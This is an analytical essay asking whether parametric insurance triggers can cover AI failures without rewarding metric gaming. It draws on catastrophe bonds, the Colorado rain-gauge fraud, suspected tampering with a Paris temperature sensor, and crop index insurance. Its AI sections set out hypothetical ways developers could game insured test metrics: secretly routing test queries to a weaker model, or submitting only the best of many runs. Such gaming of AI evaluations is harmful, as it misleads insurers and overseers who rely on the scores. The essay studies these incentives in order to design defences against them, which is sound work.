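# Whether parametric triggers can price AI failure without rewarding metric gaming

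## How parametric insurance works and what it assumes about the measurement

Parametric insurance pays a preset sum when a measured quantity crosses an agreed threshold, regardless of how much the buyer lost. A hotel on a hurricane coast might buy a policy that pays $1 million if a particular weather station records winds above 50 metres per second. After a storm, the insurer checks the station's reading instead of inspecting the hotel, and pays either the full $1 million or nothing. Most parametric policies cover weather and earthquakes, but insurers have begun to try them for failures of artificial intelligence (AI), where the measured quantity might be a model's error rate or a count of incidents.

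Ordinary insurance is indemnity insurance. An adjuster assesses the damage, and the insurer pays that amount less a deductible, the part the buyer bears. Avanzi, Falden and Steffensen (2025), in *When Indemnity Insurance Fails*, put the two kinds of contract into one model. Suppose N damaging events happen in a year, and event i costs Yᵢ. With a deductible d and a fixed parametric payment k per event, the payouts are:

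- indemnity: the sum over all events of max(Yᵢ − d, 0)
- parametric: k × N

A parametric payout does not depend on the size of the loss. That makes claims quick and cheap to handle, since the insurer only has to count events. Avanzi and colleagues give two examples. Redicova, sold mainly in Queensland, covers banana farmers and others against cyclones, using wind speeds from Australia's Bureau of Meteorology. FloodFlash attaches a depth sensor to the insured building and pays more as the water rises. In their model, a household with a small budget may be able to afford indemnity cover only with a deductible so large that the policy is nearly worthless. A modest fixed payment then does more good, but the advantage disappears once the household can afford proper indemnity cover.

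Because the payment doesn't depend on the loss, the buyer profits from the disaster if the payment k is larger than the loss Yᵢ. Avanzi and colleagues are not very worried about this, because catastrophic losses usually exceed any affordable payment and the insured has "no meaningful control" over whether a flood or cyclone happens. *Federated Learning for the Design of Parametric Insurance Indices* (2026), which designs weather cover for renewable-energy producers, goes further and calls its index "immune to manipulation or moral hazard" because it depends only on publicly observable weather.

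Both arguments assume that nobody with a stake in the payout can influence the measured value. For hurricanes, this is nearly true of the wind and somewhat less true of the instrument that measures it. For AI, it is often false, because a developer may run the test, choose which model version is tested, and write the incident report.

### Catastrophe bonds and their triggers

The largest body of experience with triggers comes from catastrophe bonds, which move disaster risk from insurers and governments to investors. *Catastrophe Bonds* (Braun and Kousky, 2021) describes the usual structure. The sponsor, which is the party that wants protection, sets up a separate company called a special-purpose vehicle that the sponsor's bankruptcy cannot reach. The vehicle sells bonds to investors and puts their money into safe collateral, such as US Treasury bills, held in a trust account. The sponsor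 pays the vehicle a premium, and investors receive a coupon made up of that premium and the interest on the collateral. If the defined catastrophe occurs, the vehicle gives some or all of the collateral to the sponsor. Otherwise the investors get their principal back, typically after three years. Because the money is already in trust, the sponsor does not have to rely on anyone's ability to pay after a disaster.

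The contract fixes how much principal investors lose. *Design and pricing of a transparent parametric-modeled loss CAT bond* (Ery and Koch, 2026) sets out a version in which investors start to lose principal at an attachment point *a* and lose all of it at an exhaustion point *e*. For a trigger quantity S between the two, the share lost is (S − a) / (e − a). If *a* and *e* are equal, investors lose either all of the principal or none of it. Suppose a $200 million bond attaches at $1 billion of losses and exhausts at $1.2 billion. If a storm costs $1.05 billion, investors lose a quarter of the principal and the sponsor collects $50 million.

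To price the bond, a specialist firm estimates its expected loss, the average share of principal that investors will lose in a year. Investors demand a spread (the coupon above the interest on the collateral) well above that. In its *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026), the trade publication Artemis gives an average spread of 6.63%, which is 3.74 percentage points above expected loss. At those averages, the sponsor of a $200 million bond pays about $13.3 million a year to cover an average annual loss of about $5.8 million. The expected loss estimate comes from models that combine the science of natural disasters with data on buildings and policy terms, and it doesn't account for a sponsor who tries to trigger a payout.

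How much room a sponsor has to do so depends on the trigger. Braun and Kousky, Ery and Koch, and the US brokerage regulator FINRA, in FINRA's *Insurance-Linked Securities*, all distinguish the same four main types and broadly agree on how they compare:

| Trigger | What has to cross the threshold | Sponsor's influence on the result | Gap between payout and sponsor's loss | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
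| Indemnity | The sponsor's own losses | Greatest | Smallest | Slow |
| Industry-loss | Losses of the whole insurance industry, from an independent index | Minimal | Moderate | Slow |
| Modelled-loss | The sponsor's losses as an outside model estimates them from the event's physical data | Less than indemnity | Moderate | Faster |
| Parametric | A physical reading such as wind speed or ground acceleration | Least | Largest | Fastest |

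With an indemnity trigger, the sponsor can act in ways that investors cannot easily see. Braun and Kousky say an insurer could relax its underwriting and claims handling once the bond is in place. Ery and Koch add that it could file an inaccurate loss report or sell more policies in the region the bond covers, though contracts limit growth in exposure and reset the terms each year. An industry-loss index removes most of this risk because one insurer is a small part of the total. Braun and Kousky say the index solves the problem. FINRA calls the potential for influence "minimal", which seems safer because the index compiler adds up insurers' own reports and some insurers are large.

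Parametric triggers look best on transparency, but hardly anyone in this market uses them. In the second quarter of 2026, Artemis counted 81% of new issuance with indemnity triggers, 15% with industry-loss triggers and just over 3% with parametric ones. Indemnity's share has also risen steadily, from 67.5% in 2022 to almost 78% for 2026 so far, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe bond market shifts further towards indemnity triggers and per-occurrence coverage* (2026). Part of the reason is that more primary insurers now sponsor bonds and want them to match their ordinary reinsurance. But the pattern also suggests that sponsors who can get indemnity cover will accept slower payment and more suspicious investors to avoid the gap in the fourth column.

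### Basis risk

That gap is basis risk: the risk that payout and loss differ, because the trigger misses a real loss or pays without one. Suppose the hotel's broker, with the $1 million wind policy in hand, works out the following chances for any one year (the figures are invented):

| | Trigger fires | Trigger does not fire |
|---|---|---|
| **Hotel suffers storm damage** | 3%: the cover works | 1%: damage and no money |
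| **Hotel suffers no storm damage** | 2%: money and no damage | 94%: nothing happens |

The hotel suffers damage in four years out of a hundred, and in one of those it receives nothing. The policy pays in five years out of a hundred, and in two of those the hotel is undamaged. Even when the hotel is damaged and the policy pays (the top-left cell), the payout may not match the loss. A storm that does $1.6 million of damage, for example, leaves the hotel $600,000 short.

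The insurer's expected payout is 5% of $1 million, or $50,000 a year, and would be the same even if the hotel were undamaged every time the policy paid. So an insurer can price a parametric policy correctly and make money on it while the policy does very little for the buyer.

Good design reduces the mismatch between payouts and losses. After Hurricane Sandy flooded New York's subway in 2012, the city's transport authority struggled to buy insurance and in 2013 turned to a $200 million parametric bond. Braun and Kousky explain that its trigger used water heights at tidal gauges chosen because they track subway flooding closely. In the United States, FloodFlash requires proof of some damage before it pays, so it almost never pays a policyholder who had no loss (the bottom-left cell).

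An opinion piece in Insurance Journal objects that indemnity insurance has basis risk too. A parametric hail policy may pay nothing because the stones were slightly too small or fell outside the agreed area, but a conventional policy can also disappoint through its deductible, its exclusions or a badly handled claim. The objection is fair, but it covers only the top row of the table. An honest claimant on an indemnity policy never collects for a loss that did not occur, whereas a parametric policyholder can, which creates a reason to manipulate any trigger the policyholder can influence.

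### Moral hazard and trigger manipulation

Moral hazard means taking less care, or more risk, because someone else bears the loss. A typical case is a hotel that stops maintaining its storm shutters once it has insurance. Trigger manipulation changes the measurement or its reporting without changing the risk, as when the hotel's owner bribes a technician to alter the weather station's log. Arson doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the owner causes a real loss on purpose.

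*Insurance design and arson-type risks* (2021) studies how carelessness and sabotage interact under indemnity cover. It finds that a contract designed to limit ordinary carelessness often also meets a "no-sabotage" condition, which roughly means that a bigger loss never leaves the insured better off. An owner who still bears part of every loss has no reason to burn the building down. This protection comes from tying the payout to the loss. The paper acknowledges that arson and insurance fraud happen anyway, so the result describes an idealized case.

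Parametric insurance separates the payout from the policyholder's loss. This makes carelessness less of a problem, because a hotel with better shutters suffers less damage but receives the same payout. It also increases the risk of manipulation, because an owner who can influence the measurement can collect without losing anything.

AI insurance also faces ordinary moral hazard. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) models a company that provides AI agents, software that carries out tasks on its own. If insurance covers every loss and the provider has no liability, the provider spends as little as it can on safety, which is less than would be best for society. Insured customers may also use agents where mistakes cause larger losses. Both behaviors increase the actual risk, which an accurate measurement would show. Manipulation corrupts the measurement, so it does not help much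 to have the same party improve the same kind of measurement.

### When manipulation pays

A simple condition captures the incentive. Let B be the payout, Δp the increase in the probability of payout that the distortion brings about, C the cost of the distortion, q the chance of getting caught and F the penalty in that case. Manipulation pays when

Δp × B > C + q × F.

For a hurricane policy that relies on an official, well-guarded network of stations, Δp is close to zero for any C the owner could afford, so the condition fails.

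In a hypothetical AI case, a developer holds a policy that pays $20 million if its model's error rate on an agreed monthly test exceeds 8% at any time in the year. The chance of that is 4% if the developer runs everything honestly. But the developer hosts the model and could secretly send the test questions to a cheaper, weaker version, which would raise the chance to 34%. So Δp is 0.30 and the gain is 0.30 × $20 million = $6 million. The rerouting costs $0.5 million in staff time and risk to service. The insurer has a 10% chance of finding out, in which case the developer would lose $30 million in damages, forfeited payout and lost customers, so the expected penalty is $3 million. The right-hand side is therefore $3.5 million, and the developer can expect to gain $2.5 million by cheating.

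The insurer had priced in an expected payout of $0.8 million (4% of $20 million) but actually faces $6.8 million. In this example, it can remove the incentive to manipulate the metric by raising the chance of detection above about 18% or by cutting the payout below about $11.7 million. The payout limit is perhaps the more useful figure. In general, a metric with a given manipulation cost can safely carry insurance of at most (C + q × F) / Δp.

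Many firms would refuse to commit fraud even when the expected gain is positive, but much of the possible distortion of AI metrics would not look like fraud. When to schedule the test, which version of the model counts as insured, and whether an odd event was an "incident" are all judgement calls, for which q × F may be very small.

Financial economists have studied the same inequality. *From Means to Medians* (2025) ranks benchmarks by the minimum cost of shifting them by a given amount, with the most expensive to shift ranked best. *Manipulation, Informed Trading, and Regulation in Leveraged Event-Linked Markets* (2026) compares a trader's gain, the size of the position times the shift in price, with the cost of the trades that produce the shift. Under its assumptions, the cost of each further shift grows without limit, so a bigger position does not bring unlimited profit. There is little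 reason to expect the same limit with an AI test score, because sending test questions to a weaker model costs about the same whether the policy pays $1 million or $1 billion.

Random noise in the settlement also weakens the incentive to manipulate it, but adds basis risk. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) models a contract that pays 1 or 0 according to an asset's closing price plus some noise, where the contract holder can trade the asset in the last moments. The expected payoff rises linearly from 0 to 1 across a price band of width 2ε, where ε is the size of the noise. Within the band, pushing the price by x raises the expected payoff by x/(2ε), so doubling the noise halves the gain from the same push. Enough noise makes manipulation unprofitable, but by then the payout is random and unrelated to the price, which is the worst kind of basis risk for an insurance buyer.

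### Two directions of gaming

A parametric contract has to work whether the developer wants its error rate to look bad, like the hypothetical developer, or good, as real developers usually do.

Anyone who receives the payout gains when the trigger fires. But a bad number can raise next year's premium, invite lawsuits, or frighten customers, and a party that fears those things wants the number to look good. Insurers are about to give developers another reason to want good numbers. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, recommend that insurers use performance evaluation scores in pricing to stand in for the claims data they lack. A score used this way is a pricing metric, which helps set the premium but does not decide the payout. Suppose an insurer charges $3 million for a model with a 6% error rate and $1.5 million for one with 3%. A developer whose model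 usually scores 6% could run the test ten times and submit only the best result. If that result is 3%, the developer saves $1.5 million, minus the cost of nine extra runs.

Whether a developer overstates or understates failures depends on the sums and on who receives the money. If a failed test brings the developer $20 million from its insurer but costs it $50 million in lost business, it will hide the failure, and the policy will pay too seldom. If the payout goes to the people harmed, or to a public fund, the developer has reason only to understate failures. A trigger that relies on the developer's own incident reports would then tend to miss failures that should lead to a payout.

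When the same score sets the premium and triggers the payout, a policyholder profits most by scoring well at signing and badly some months later, so the incentives to score well and to score badly need not cancel out. An insurer therefore has to check for both inflated scores and false claims.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, describes the general problem that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. An insurer estimates how a test score relates to real harm from a period when little money depended on the score, then writes a contract that makes money depend on it. In the hotel's table, gaming raises the probability of the two cells where payout and loss disagree, so basis risk measured before the contract starts is probably an underestimate.

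### Why insurers consider parametric cover for AI

Given all this, parametric cover for AI may seem a strange idea. Its appeal comes mostly from how badly AI losses suit indemnity insurance.

Companies want AI insurance, but insurers are offering less of it. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) surveyed 600 people who make insurance decisions for companies in six countries, and more than 90% saw a need for AI cover. Their report, *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, was written for the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank. US state regulators have approved over 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by the Washington research institute CSIS.

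Insurers have very little loss history to price from, and it goes out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues note that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so a model fitted to past claims describes systems that customers have already replaced. The few known losses also vary widely in size. CSIS lists cases of AI systems producing false content, from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline to a $110 million defamation claim against Google. It also includes Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which was not about false content, but even without that case an average loss would be of little use.

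The cause of an AI loss is also hard to establish. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write that "the coverage problem begins with causation." A loss might come from the model's output, a malicious prompt, a compromised tool, an employee who trusted the system too readily, or a vendor's failure, and each cause points to a different policy. For example, an invented legal citation looks like professional negligence, and a faked video of an executive looks like crime. An indemnity insurer has to settle such questions before it pays.

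This makes slow claims likely, though the evidence is mostly by analogy. Braun and Kousky observe that catastrophe bonds with indemnity triggers pay late because losses must first be reported and verified, and disputed AI claims would probably not settle faster than hurricane claims. Jia and colleagues report that some insurers are trying parametric triggers for AI to simplify claims, and they describe the trigger in Munich Re's existing cover for AI performance as "parametric-like". Cyber risk offers a partial precedent. *Parametric insurance for extreme risks* (2023) simulates data breach cover that uses the volume of stolen data as a proxy for the cost, but cautions that parametric insurance is no "miracle solution" when claims are very large.

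Parametric cover largely removes disputes over what caused a loss, since payment depends only on whether the measurement crossed the threshold. It helps less with missing history, because the insurer still needs to know the probability that the trigger will fire. However, the insurer can generate test scores on demand, which it cannot do with lawsuits. Parametric cover does not reduce the correlation between losses. If a thousand companies rely on one model, a single defect can trigger a thousand policies at once.

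The Geneva Association report also lists information asymmetry among the worst obstacles to insuring generative AI, alongside the size of the maximum and average loss. Insurers struggle to verify what their customers do with AI and how carefully they do it. Under a parametric contract, the insurer does not have to check this at claim time, because the payout depends on a measured number. But in many proposed arrangements the customer or its supplier produces that number, so the insurer has to check whether they measured it honestly, which may be no easier.

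## Rainfall insurance in Colorado and a temperature bet in Paris: tampering with the sensor

Weather is usually a safe trigger for parametric insurance because policyholders can't control it, but they can tamper with the instruments that measure it. Between July 2016 and June 2017, two ranchers in southeastern Colorado, Patrick Esch and Ed Dean Jagers, sabotaged government rain gauges in two states and collected about $3 million in drought insurance. Tampering may also have caused two strange readings from a temperature sensor at a Paris airport in April 2026, but nobody has proved it.

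### How the rainfall index pays

The US government backs two very similar rainfall insurance plans for land that feeds livestock. Pasture, Rangeland and Forage covers perennial grass and hay, while Annual Forage covers crops that farmers sow each year for feed. Private companies sell the policies, and the Risk Management Agency, part of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), reinsures them.

According to The Colorado Sun, the map is divided into cells 17 miles on a side, each with at least four reliable weather stations. The farmer chooses the two-month periods that matter most for the crop, such as April and May for hay, and a coverage level, set as a percentage of the cell's long-term average rainfall. The policy pays if rainfall in the cell during a chosen period is below that percentage, according to data from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Nobody inspects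 the field, so a farmer whose grass grew well still gets the money.

When the recorded rainfall r is below the coverage level c, both as percentages of normal, the policy pays (c − r) / c of the sum insured for that period, so the payment increases with the shortfall.

Suppose a cell has four gauges that count equally (the real calculation is more complicated), the farmer has 90% coverage, and rainfall is exactly normal. Accurate readings give an index of 100 and no payment. Sealing just one gauge for the whole two months lowers the index to 75 and triggers a payment of 17% of the sum insured. Sealing a second lowers the index to 50 and raises the payment to 44%.

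The sum insured could also be far too high. The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Annual Forage Program and Followup on Pasture, Rangeland, and Forage Program Recommendations*, an audit from July 2019, reports that Annual Forage based it on statewide hay yields and prices, and let farmers raise the result to as much as 150% for especially fertile land without showing that theirs qualified. The auditors found one unirrigated property insured for $478.06 an acre when its soil justified $120.40. Farmers also needed little cash to take part. According to The Colorado Sun, $2,000 of potential payout might cost about $200 in premium. The government pays roughly half of that, and the farmer's share is due only at the end of the season.

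### Which plan the ranchers defrauded

Press accounts disagree on which insurance program was involved. The Colorado Sun names Pasture, Rangeland and Forage, while AgWeb's *Rain Robbers* names Annual Forage. The criminal charges refer only to "rainfall index" policies.

Official documents suggest that the plan was Annual Forage. The inspector general found that false readings had led to at least $8.52 million in excess Annual Forage payments in one state for the 2017 crop year, about $3.54 million of it to three producers. The audit doesn't name the producers, but a footnote places them in Colorado, and the only Colorado county the auditors visited was Baca, where Esch and Jagers lived. The timing also fits, since *Expansion of the Rainfall Index-Annual Forage Plan of Insurance* (Witt, 2015), an official bulletin, opened the plan to every Colorado county from the 2016 crop year.

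Both plans use the same rainfall data, so a blocked gauge distorts payments under both. The auditors' figure of $8.52 million covers only Annual Forage, which is now much smaller than the other plan. The USDA Risk Management Agency's *Colorado State Profile 2025* (2026) lists 443,469 insured acres in Colorado under Annual Forage and 13.4 million under Pasture, Rangeland and Forage. The full cost of the false readings was therefore probably higher than $8.52 million, but how much higher depends on how many acres were in the affected cells in 2017.

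### How they did it

An automatic rain gauge funnels water into a tiny bucket, which tips after every hundredth of an inch of rain and closes an electrical circuit. If someone keeps water from reaching the bucket, the gauge sends no signal, and the data look the same as they would in a drought. Someone has to visit the gauge to tell sabotage from drought.

The *Indictment* (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, 2023) of Mark Fox, a farmhand who worked for Esch, describes the scheme. The conspirators agreed to tamper with gauges in "zones of responsibility". Esch poured silicone into funnels, cut wires and took gauges apart. Jagers covered a gauge in Lamar with a metal disc when it rained. Fox punched holes in the collectors so the water leaked out. Over two days in late March 2017, members of the group damaged or covered gauges in Ordway and Springfield, Colorado, and in Syracuse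 and Coolidge, Kansas.

Fox received three cheques totalling $2,500 for this work in April 2017. The grand jury listed nine insurance cheques for Esch and Jagers, one from February 2017 and eight from roughly the last week of June, totalling about $3.15 million. AgWeb puts the false claims at $3,131,066.65.

Sources differ on how many gauges were tampered with. 9NEWS's *How a farmer's crime with pie pans led to a federal felony* reports that the plea agreement of Jagers' son Trey, who put a cake pan over the Springfield gauge, mentions at least eight. NOAA found evidence of tampering at 11 gauges in the inspector general's review, and AgWeb reports at least 16.

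### How it came to light

Weather Service staff in Pueblo, Colorado, saw storms on radar pass over gauges that recorded no rain. Technicians then began to report cut wires, plugged funnels and baking pans. Jennifer Stark, who ran the office, told The Colorado Sun that she and her staff first looked for equipment faults because sabotage hadn't occurred to them.

Meanwhile, USDA investigators had noticed unusually high insurance payouts in the same area. The weather office knew about the broken gauges and the crop insurance agency about the suspicious claims, but the pattern made sense only when they shared this information in early 2017. In December 2016, about six months before the largest cheques went out, an outside company had already warned the agency that gauges showed signs of tampering. The inspector general found that the agency had no system for spotting abnormal rainfall data, and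 that outsiders had reported every instance of tampering the auditors reviewed.

The case then moved slowly, as dates from the audit, The Colorado Sun and federal prosecutors show:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-to-late 2015 | Tampering begins, according to NOAA officials |
| December 2016 | An outside company warns the Risk Management Agency |
| January–April 2017 | Field crews find more than a dozen cases of damage |
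| June 2017 | Esch and Jagers deposit most of the money |
| July 2019 | The inspector general publishes the audit |
| December 2020 | A whistleblower suit begins, with Fox as the whistleblower |
| May 2022 | Trey Jagers pleads guilty |
| September 2023 | Esch and Jagers sign plea agreements |
| Early 2024 | Both men go to prison, and prosecutors announce the civil settlement |

Fox, the whistleblower, had damaged gauges himself, and for years he demanded money from Esch for his silence. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Fox died in 2023 after escaping from jail, where he was held on unrelated charges, and his estate received about $500,000.

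Fox also claimed that the fraud began in 2010 or earlier. Prosecutors looked into other years but ran into the statute of limitations. Fox is not a reliable source, and Annual Forage did not exist in Colorado in 2010, so any fraud then must have involved a different policy.

### Whether it paid

Esch was sentenced to two months in prison and Jagers to six, according to *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison*, a February 2024 press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado. They also owed a combined $3.1 million in restitution and $3.5 million in a civil settlement.

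These figures fit into the condition from the previous section, under which manipulation pays when Δp × B > C + q × F. The payout B was about $3.1 million. Restitution came to almost the same amount, so it seems fair to treat the whole payout as the result of tampering and set Δp to 1. The cost C was tiny at the time: silicone, petrol and Fox's wages. Esch later paid Fox more than $70,000 in bail and cash, so $0.1 million is a generous allowance. The financial penalty F was $6.6 million. The condition becomes

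$3.1 million > $0.1 million + q × $6.6 million,

which holds for any chance of getting caught below about 45%. At a 10% chance, the expected gain would have been over $2.3 million, and the gauges could safely have supported only about $760,000 of cover for the two men.

This calculation leaves out prison, which many people would pay a great deal to avoid. Trey Jagers' charge alone carried up to five years. The calculation also treats F as fixed, although nearly half of F was restitution of the payout. If the ranchers had stolen twice as much, they would have owed twice the restitution, but only if they were caught.

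The true q is unknown. The conspirators left cake pans and silicone in plain view, which suggests they thought q was low. The auditors concluded that people could easily manipulate the readings and go undetected for long periods. The Weather Service built this network to observe the weather, and some of its gauges stood alone on open grassland. NOAA's records go back to the 1940s, long before insurance payments depended on them.

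### Policyholders who kept the money

Everyone with a policy in an affected grid cell got the same false index. If $3.54 million of the excess went to the three producers in the audit, about $5 million went to others. Some of them may have known about the scheme, since the civil settlement, as quoted by AgWeb, refers to other policyholders "affiliated with" Esch and Jagers. But The Colorado Sun reports that investigators took care not to draw in innocent growers, who could have received money for a drought that never happened and not known why.

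The inspector general recommended recovering the full $8.52 million, but the Risk Management Agency refused. Under section 8(e) of the policy terms, the agency's final published index is "conclusively presumed to be accurate", and the agency expected to lose in court if it tried to change the index. The auditors accepted this.

The rule is harsh on taxpayers but has a sensible purpose. A farmer who receives a drought payment in June needs to know that nobody will ask for it back in 2019 because of someone else's crime. Reopening old readings would also bring back the slow disputes that parametric cover is meant to avoid. But the same wording protects a false reading that is too high. If a faulty gauge recorded rain that never fell, farmers with parched fields would apparently have no claim. (Even honest gauges can miss a farmer's loss, a problem of basis risk that the next section takes up.)

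Who loses from a false reading also matters. No policyholder in Baca County was worse off because the gauges read low, so none had a financial reason to complain. Insurers and the government bore the losses, and the government agency was not checking the data.

### Cross-checking against neighbouring sensors

The obvious defence is to compare each gauge with its neighbours. In a second state, the inspector general found a gauge that had recorded no rain for eight months while others nearby recorded plenty. The cause may have been accidental, but comparing the readings would have exposed the problem much sooner.

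One missed storm is weak evidence against a gauge, because thunderstorms on the plains can soak one town and miss the next. Repeated misses are much stronger evidence. Suppose a working gauge stays dry in one out of five storms that its neighbours record. If storms are independent, the chance of it missing ten in a row is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. A blocked funnel or a broken wire would be far more likely than bad luck.

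The method works less well if the same people also tamper with the neighbouring gauges. Esch's group tampered with gauges in several towns, and two blocked gauges will show the same false drought. Radar helps because it detects rain without relying on the gauges, and a farmer can't block it. The Pueblo staff first became suspicious because of radar.

The agency told the auditors that NOAA had since introduced quality controls, which remove a suspicious gauge from the data until someone has investigated and cleared it. The check therefore happens before payment, which matters because section 8(e) makes the published index final. Stark told The Colorado Sun that her colleagues had discussed a fence for the Springfield site, but fortifying hundreds of stations across the West would be impractical.

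### The suspected tampering in Paris

Polymarket is an online prediction market where people can bet on events such as a city's highest temperature on a given day. In early April 2026 it used a single sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport, belonging to the national weather service, Météo-France, to settle its Paris temperature bets. Euronews (2026) places the sensor near the airport's perimeter.

On the evenings of 6 and 15 April, the temperature readings jumped by 4°C and 5°C, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Each jump set that day's high. On 15 April, the reading had reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and fallen to 16.9°C before it rose to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. Humidity fell sharply at about the same time.

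NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that one trader staked $119 on the second day and made a profit of $21,398. That payout implies a market probability of about one in 180. Insurance Journal describes the bet as one that 18°C would not be the day's high, while CNN describes it as a bet on 22°C. Either bet would have won because of the spike. Euronews reports that another trader made almost €30,000 on the first spike by betting on more than 21°C when the consensus was 18°C.

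The case for tampering is strong but circumstantial. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area recorded the second spike, and that the winning bet was 20 times the trader's usual size. The trader later deleted the account. The bet is suspicious, but it doesn't show that the trader touched the sensor. Météo-France inspected the equipment and told DL News that it had filed a police complaint based on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" as well as the sensor data. The popular story that someone used a hair dryer comes from online forums.

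In a mid-May Philadelphia Inquirer piece, *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather*, the historian Jamie Pietruska still described the tampering as alleged. No arrest or official finding appears to have become public since.

If someone did heat the sensor, that was much easier than the tampering in Colorado. The ranchers had to keep going back because a two-month rainfall total depends on many storms and several gauges. A few minutes of hot air can change a daily maximum, since it is the highest single reading at one station. The gain was also much smaller, at about $21,000.

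Detection was far quicker in Paris. The weather association Infoclimat flagged both spikes to Météo-France, according to CNN, and Polymarket traders and independent meteorologists questioned the readings on a French weather forum. In a betting market, a trader who wins on a false reading takes money from other traders, so the losers had a reason to complain, unlike the growers of Baca County. Ruben Hallali, who runs the weather firm HD Rain, also reported the anomaly. He told Insurance Journal that he spotted it quickly because his firm certifies parametric insurance for clients at the airport and watches the station closely.

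The winning trader collected anyway. On 19 April Polymarket moved its Paris bets to a sensor at another airport, Le Bourget. The bets still depend on one instrument, so someone could fake a hot day by tampering with the new sensor. A later section compares designs that combine several instruments.

Tampering can also happen after the instrument has taken its reading. Pietruska recounts that in the 1920s, when Americans bet heavily on the daily temperature, gamblers in St. Louis and other cities offered weather officials up to $1,000 to falsify the figures printed in newspapers. Other gamblers in St. Louis altered the reports while messenger boys were carrying them to the newspaper offices. The Weather Bureau then asked editors to reject any report with erasures. Catching either trick would have required checking the printed figure against the station's own log, since comparing thermometers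 would not have exposed an altered number that was still plausible.

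## Drought insurance in India, Kenya and Malawi: payouts that miss the loss

Parametric drought cover, which agricultural economists call index insurance, can fail the farmer who buys it even if every rain gauge is accurate. Rain may fall on the weather station and miss the field, or pests may eat a well-watered crop. Economists have measured how often policies in India and Kenya fail to pay for losses. In Malawi, the national policy failed to pay in 2016 because of one outdated entry in a computer model.

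### India: total losses without a payout

India launched its Weather Based Crop Insurance Scheme in 2007, and by 2010–11 more than 9 million farmers held its policies. Most had to buy them because they had bank loans. A formula sets each policy's payout using readings from a particular weather station.

Clarke, Mahul and colleagues (2012), in *Weather Based Crop Insurance in India*, examined all 270 policies sold in one state in one year, covering 12 crops in 13 districts. They put the weather records for 1999 to 2007 through each formula to see what it would have paid, and compared the results with average crop yields in each subdistrict:

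| Average yield in the subdistrict | Chance of any payout | Average payout, as a share of the sum insured |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | About 67% | 12% |
| Twice the normal yield | 45% | 6% |

After a total loss, farmers had about a one-in-three chance of receiving no payout. The average correlation between payouts and yields was −0.14, where −1 would be a perfect match. For some crops the correlation was positive, so the policies tended to pay more in better years.

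This link is surprisingly weak for a country where harvests depend so much on rain. A policy brief from the International Growth Centre (2012) cites an estimate that variation in rainfall causes about 90% of the variation in India's crop production. The payout formulas are probably part of the problem. Some policies paid for a long run of days without rain. If 2 mm fell on day 15 of a 30-day drought, the count started again, although most of the crop would probably still die. Others used total rainfall for the season, so a few heavy storms could offset a long dry spell. Clarke, Mahul and colleagues found that insurers had done very little statistical work to choose between formulas.

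The one-in-three figure is rough. The yield data came from sample harvests called crop-cutting experiments, which had also determined payouts under an older insurance scheme. Officials may have understated some yields to trigger claims, so some of the "total losses" may not have been real. The high rate of payouts in good years is more reliable, since there is little sign that anyone overstated yields. Subdistrict averages also hide differences between farms, so individual farmers probably faced more basis risk than these figures show. New weather stations may have reduced that risk since.

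The older scheme measured something closer to the farmer's loss, but people could distort it more easily than weather readings. Even weather readings could be manipulated, though. In the winter season of 2010–11, farmers reportedly put ice around temperature sensors to fake a frost.

Some insurers also improved their odds, according to reports that Clarke and colleagues cite. They set prices from historical weather, then shortened the sales period when the forecast pointed to payouts and extended it when it didn't. This doesn't change the measurement, but it makes the policy worth less than its record suggests.

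### Kenya: a careful index that leaves most of the risk

Index-based livestock insurance in northern Kenya is closer to a best case. Since 2010, herders in the Marsabit district have been able to buy cover that uses satellite images of vegetation to predict what share of the animals in an area will die. If the prediction is above 15%, the policy pays the excess, so for a prediction of 40% it pays 25% of the herd's insured value. The designers fitted the formula to records of past herd losses to keep basis risk low.

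Jensen, Barrett and Mude (2014), in *Basis Risk and the Welfare Gains from Index Insurance*, used surveys of 736 households over eight seasons to check how well this worked. Since both the index and the loss are death rates, they could split the difference between them into two parts:

household loss − index = (area average loss − index) + (household loss − area average loss)

The first bracket is design error, which a better formula could reduce. The second is the household's luck relative to its neighbours, which no area-wide index can cover.

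The index removed about 63% of the risk from severe losses that affected a whole area. But these shared losses were a fairly small part of the losses households faced, so full insurance still left herders with about 69% of their original risk from large losses. The published version, *Index insurance quality and basis risk* (2016), reports both figures. Risk here means the average squared size of losses beyond the 15% threshold, so the largest losses count most.

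In 32 combinations of area and season, the index also triggered a payout eight times when average losses were below the threshold, and failed to trigger one four times when they were above it. Shared losses accounted for less than 15% of the total risk in five of the 16 localities, so even a perfect area index would have covered little of the risk there. In four others they accounted for more than 40%.

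Jensen and colleagues still estimate that most households would gain from the insurance at its full commercial price. That estimate may be slightly too high or too low, because the sample leaves out households that had no animals in some survey round, which may have suffered the worst shocks. In 16 of the 5,888 household-seasons, the household lost nearly every animal and, if fully insured, would have received little or no payout and owed a premium larger than the combined value of that payout and its surviving animals.

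### Why a cautious farmer might refuse

That last outcome is rare, but it is central to the theory of who should buy index insurance. In *A Theory of Rational Demand for Index Insurance* (2011, journal version 2016), Clarke argues that many farmers who don't buy it are making a sensible choice. Researchers had been puzzled that few farmers bought it voluntarily and that the most risk-averse bought least. They usually blamed distrust, poor understanding or a lack of cash. In trials in two Indian states, only 5–10% of households bought cover, even though most named rainfall as their biggest risk.

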